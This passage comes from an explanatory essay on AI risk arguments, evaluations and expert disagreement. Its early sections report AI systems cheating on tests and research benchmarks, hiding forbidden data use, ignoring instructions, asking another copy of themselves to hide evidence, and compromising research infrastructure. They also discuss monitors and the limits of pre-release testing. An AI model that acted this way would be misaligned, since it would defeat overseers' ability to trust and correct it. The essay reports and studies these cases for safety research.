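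The cheating is relevant to friendly goals, while the horizon figures measure only ability. Passing METR's hidden tests is a proxy goal, meant to show that a program works. The model found ways to pass that METR didn't intend, so the score failed to specify what METR wanted. METR also counts using a strategy that a task forbids as cheating, and in those cases the problem is that the model doesn't follow an instruction it was given. METR noted that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the behaviour may be easy to prevent.

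A very capable model that didn't exploit such loopholes would have been evidence against the Institute's worry. Kirgis and colleagues saw something close to this, finding no significant cheating in the records of their experiments. Opus 4.8 began with claims that would have made a more exciting paper, but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. However, it gradually stopped following explicit instructions about page limits and how long to spend exploring, even though these goals were easy to specify. Kirgis and colleagues thought it had lost track of the instructions as its working memory filled up, which is a more mundane problem than the one the Institute described.

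Future results may be harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model shows fewer problems, either its goals are better or it has learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that testing a model before release can't distinguish between these explanations, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

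Outside formal tests, OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some of its training for two weeks. The incident shows that capable agents can overstep the limits people set for them, but it doesn't by itself show whether these agents were pursuing an assigned goal too hard or had picked up a different one. The two problems would need different remedies.

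Company monitoring figures are even less informative about goals. Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The monitor may have blocked some harmless decisions and missed some harmful ones, so the rate depends on the monitor's strictness as well as the agents' behavior.

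### Automated work on alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom work with Anthropic, report a more hopeful result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery, seeking power and exploiting a proxy for the intended goal, and had AI look for ways to train each one away.

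For each fault, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small language model, received its scores on three to five safety benchmarks, and then tried again. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean because it drops more than an ordinary average when a method does poorly on one benchmark. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

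The AI doing the research never saw the benchmark questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each fault secret. The best method improved the score on the secret benchmark for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and to almost all of the longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Improvement only on the benchmarks the AI was working on would have been evidence that people can't train even a narrow goal into a model. The improvement did fail to generalise in this way when Chen and colleagues had the AI optimise a single benchmark.

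Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human one for all seven faults that the people worked on. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The AI's result was also the best of roughly 150 methods. Even if all of those methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

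This study is good evidence that people can specify some desirable behaviour well enough to train it into a model. But it worked because people had already broken each fault down into several things that a computer could score. Nobody has a set of benchmarks for whether a system is good for people in general. The tests also provide little evidence about whether a system would keep to its goals as it became more powerful, since most of the models were small and none was modifying itself.

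In one further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 did help to train a more advanced model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After only about 2,400 training examples, that version came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. If this works more generally, AI could help make its successors safer, the opposite of the "poisoned" development that the 22 people who wrote September's joint paper feared.

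The automated researchers sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the roughly 38 (2.4%) in which they detected cheating. Some of the automated researchers had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had hidden their use of forbidden data. The team could detect this because the rules were clear and a monitor could read the code. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear test of success, so an AI may produce work that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, and developers could then release a dangerous system believing it was safe.

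## Why outside evaluations are few and disagree

For most of the time since Yudkowsky co-founded the Institute, few outsiders examined its claims in any depth, and those who did reached different conclusions. The number of evaluations doesn't determine whether they agree, so these two facts need separate explanations. Each has several plausible causes, most of which would have effects that can be checked.

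### Garfinkel's complaint

The best-known complaint about the lack of scrutiny came from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked. He made it in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). 80,000 Hours, the careers charity behind the podcast, wrote that arguments about AI risk had motivated millions of dollars in donations and many career changes. Garfinkel thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for that level of investment. He still wanted the field to keep growing, and thought that working on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

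His own objections concerned both claims. The classic arguments often involved a "brain in a box", a single system that jumps from unimpressive to far beyond human ability. He thought that if progress is smoother, people will meet weak versions of each problem first and can learn to fix them. He also thought that even if most possible goals are dangerous, we can infer little from this about the goals AI systems will have, because engineers don't choose goals at random.

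Garfinkel's criticism itself received little formal scrutiny. The interview lasted 158 minutes, and Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he had recorded it about a year before it came out. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, which consists of 80 minutes of video, complains in its introduction that an interview is less suited to critical analysis than a formal article. A commenter on the reply did not know whether Garfinkel was still writing up parts of his argument.

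Hanson, Hibbard, Loosemore and Karnofsky all published objections to these arguments before 2020. But there was little sustained exchange in which a critic criticized an argument step by step, a defender repaired it, and other people checked the repairs.

### Why so few people wrote

One possible cause is that few people know enough about all the fields involved. Open Philanthropy's trouble finding reviewers for MIRI's papers fits this explanation. So do the results of Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey by Severin Field, who later led the interviews about automating AI research. ("P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety:

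| Idea | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals seeking the same means, such as resources) | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, though the abstract says that only 21% had heard of it. Some may also have known the idea without knowing its name, since about half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. The safety researchers in the sample knew safety terms like this one better but were less familiar with some technical parts of machine learning, so few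 people probably knew both well.

Some parts of the subject require expertise in only one field, so a shortage of people who know every field can't explain why so few experts wrote about those parts. For example, economists had the tools to study returns to research long before 2010, but apart from Hanson, hardly any applied them to self-improving AI until the 2020s.

Another possible cause is that the Institute first published its claims online and worded them loosely, which left academics with nothing definite to answer. If so, more careful versions should have drawn critics, and to some extent they did. Two years after Chalmers put the argument for an intelligence explosion to academic philosophers, a journal devoted a special issue to it. Davis reviewed Bostrom's book in the year it came out. But academic publication didn't always draw critics, and the literature stayed thin for decades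 after Good's paper.

A third possible reason is that experts feared for their reputations. The 2011 and 2025 interviews both contain signs of this fear. But it should discourage people from defending the idea much more than from attacking it, so if it were the only reason, we would expect many thorough attacks. Those were rare too, which suggests that reputation was only part of the reason.

The remaining explanation is that careful refutation brings little reward. People with objections would then tend to publish them in short or informal pieces. Chollet's essay, Barak's post and Garfinkel's interview fit this pattern. Karnofsky's critique was much longer, but it was part of his job evaluating charities. Mistakes would also survive, because nobody gains much by looking for them.

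An example of the second is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012), which reported that experts' forecasts of human-level AI were indistinguishable from non-experts'. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that this finding rested on a spreadsheet mistake. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used to separate the two groups apparently recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Five people, including Good and Schmidhuber, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

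The paper's data were public, so anyone could have noticed the mistake. Grace had been using the data for other work, and her correction came four years after the paper. She wrote that redoing the analysis properly looked straightforward but that she didn't have time. One case can't show how common such mistakes are, but low rewards for checking would explain both the delay and the unfinished correction.

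Low rewards also explain the timing of outside evaluations better than the other causes do. Between 2015 and 2025, AI self-improvement became far more important to the economics profession and governments, though economists became no better qualified to study it.

### Whether the subject is still neglected

The intelligence explosion is no longer neglected. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published at least eight papers that model how AI self-improvement might accelerate or what would limit it, and METR tested the idea with data from inside Anthropic. But independent evidence is scarce, because several of the papers share authors or estimates and AI companies hold most of the data.

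Much of this work also came out without formal peer review, as preprints or institute reports. Thorstad's critique took two years to go from working paper to journal article. At the rate METR measured for models released since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete doubles five or six times in two years, so a journal article about current systems may be out of date when it appears. Journals are better suited to arguments that don't depend on the latest model.

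Researchers have published a great deal on goal specification, including work on proxy goals, on learning what people want and on training AI to behave well, much of it at leading conferences. Some advocates have also set out the broader case for worry in a form that is easier to criticise. Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* links to Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* and to Garfinkel's review of it.

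But the Institute's whole friendly AI claim, including whether good goals would survive as an AI changed itself, has had few outside evaluations, and fewer than its claim about self-improvement. No existing system allows a direct test of the friendly AI claim, and there is no single quantity like r for economists to estimate. Most people who work on the problem every day have already decided that it is real. Only 8% of Field's respondents, or about nine people, knew coherent extrapolated volition even fairly well, and some of them were probably safety researchers.

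### An attempt to argue it out

More evaluations would not necessarily mean more agreement. If experts disagree because they haven't fully heard one another's arguments, a long and well-organised discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried such a discussion in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

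FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The worried group were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI found them partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy.

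For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group. FRI asked them to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

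| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (forecast at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (forecast at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
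| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Estimates on the main question changed only slightly, and partly because of outside events. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the political response to AI, which had grown after GPT-4's release that March. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

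FRI's result seems less surprising when compared with adversarial collaborations in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, but FRI's participants had no experiment that could settle what AI would do by 2100.

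The best crux they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 5%.

Another crux, close to the intelligence explosion, was whether the computing power needed to match the best performance in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month by 2030. Both groups thought such a fall would probably mean that AI had found ways to improve itself. The median worried participant gave the fall a 16.5% chance and would lower their estimate of catastrophe only from 25% to about 23% if it did not happen. So most of their worry did not depend on an explosion by 2030.

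The two groups wanted different evidence about AI's goals. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A breakthrough in goal specification could therefore greatly reassure the worried group without changing the sceptics' views.

### Different questions and different starting points

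Experts may seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. A person could reasonably say one in six when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, but might say four in six when asked whether one could. Estimates of P(doom) have this problem too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard way to calculate the probability.

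Differing definitions are probably not the main cause of disagreement, because FRI's two groups used the same precise definition and still ended at 0.12% and 20%. Asking about disasters that kill 60% of people didn't bring them much closer. Wording can still explain much of the difference between studies. In Grace's surveys, for example, answers depended on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations. The time frame also matters, since FRI's two groups were fairly close when asked about the next 1,000 years.

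The two groups differed more in their starting assumptions. Many sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried participants began from the observation that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

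When starting points are this far apart, even evidence that both sides accept can widen the gap. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities described in the best crux. That treats the finding as about ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who started at 25% and gave the finding the same weight would end up at 77%, so the gap between the two would grow from 25 points to 76. In practice, the worried participants gave the finding less weight, partly because some of them thought a test that found the danger would help people respond.

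It isn't clear whether the groups reason differently about everything or only about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that if the worried group trusts long theoretical arguments only when they are about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. The institute could test this by giving both groups long theoretical arguments about other subjects.

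### Knowledge of the arguments

Field attributes much of the scepticism to researchers not knowing the safety literature. His respondents' opinions fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People in the tool cluster knew fewer safety terms. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew it at least fairly well.

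Part of that difference comes from who the respondents were. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Their average answer to the statement about turning AI off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, which is too low for any of the seven to have agreed. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. If the 26 included all seven safety researchers, about 21% of the other 19 agreed. That is still only about half of 41%, but these groups are very small.

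Across all respondents, knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The opinion could also have led to the knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

Field tried to measure directly how reading affects opinions. He randomly gave respondents an extract about the dangers of technology by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and they spent less than five minutes reading, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

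FRI's sceptics had far more exposure to the arguments and could summarise the other side's views well, yet their median forecast moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Most of them were professional-quality forecasters rather than AI researchers, and FRI chose them for their scepticism, so reading the arguments might shift a typical machine-learning researcher's views more. But ignorance of the arguments can't be the whole explanation.

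Field's respondents were also less divided than the clusters suggest. While 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

### Money and employers

Financial interest can push an expert in either direction. A company benefits if people believe its AI will soon do the work of researchers, but not if they believe the same AI will be uncontrollable. A safety researcher's job depends on the danger being real. Academics may lose status or funding by taking the danger seriously, or gain funding if governments do.

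If self-interest explained most of the disagreement, people's opinions should depend on who employs them. Field's averages fit this to some extent. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But people in industry were the most opposed to the statement that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", the opposite of what we would expect if profit alone shaped their views. There were probably only 14 of them, so neither result is reliable.

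Social ties may matter as much as pay. In FRI's 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter on FRI's results argued that the personal stakes were unequal, because safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. These differences are a reason to suspect bias, but people may also join a movement because its arguments have already convinced them.

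Of the four possible causes of disagreement, different starting assumptions have the best evidence. FRI asked both groups the same question and gave them weeks to learn each other's arguments, but most of the gap remained. The study did not remove differences in interest or social ties, so these could still explain why people started from different assumptions.

### Whether AI expertise helps with forecasts

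Armstrong and Sotala thought there were strong reasons to expect AI experts to predict AI poorly, which would make it harder to decide whom to believe. Research on expert judgement suggests that experts do best on repeated tasks that can be broken into parts and give quick feedback. A forecast of human-level AI concerns something that has never happened, and the forecaster may wait decades to find out whether it was right.

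They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive from a database that the Institute's researchers had assembled. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. They also checked a popular theory that AI experts predict success just before their own deaths, and found little support for it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

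After Grace found the mistake about experts, Armstrong divided the predictions into four groups:

| Group | Expected human-level AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The AGI researchers' forecasts looked more like the futurists' than like those of other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have known more about the subject, or they may have chosen it because they already thought success was near. The table can't show which group was more accurate, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

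Forecasts whose outcomes are already known are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Not all the questions were about AI, and none was about what happens once AI can improve itself.

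Experts can make the task easier by forecasting smaller things they can soon check, such as how much of a research project an AI will complete next year. Most of the questions in FRI's adversarial collaboration will have answers by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and his co-workers say the answers may show which group forecasts AI better over a few years, but leave open how much to trust that group's forecast for 2100.
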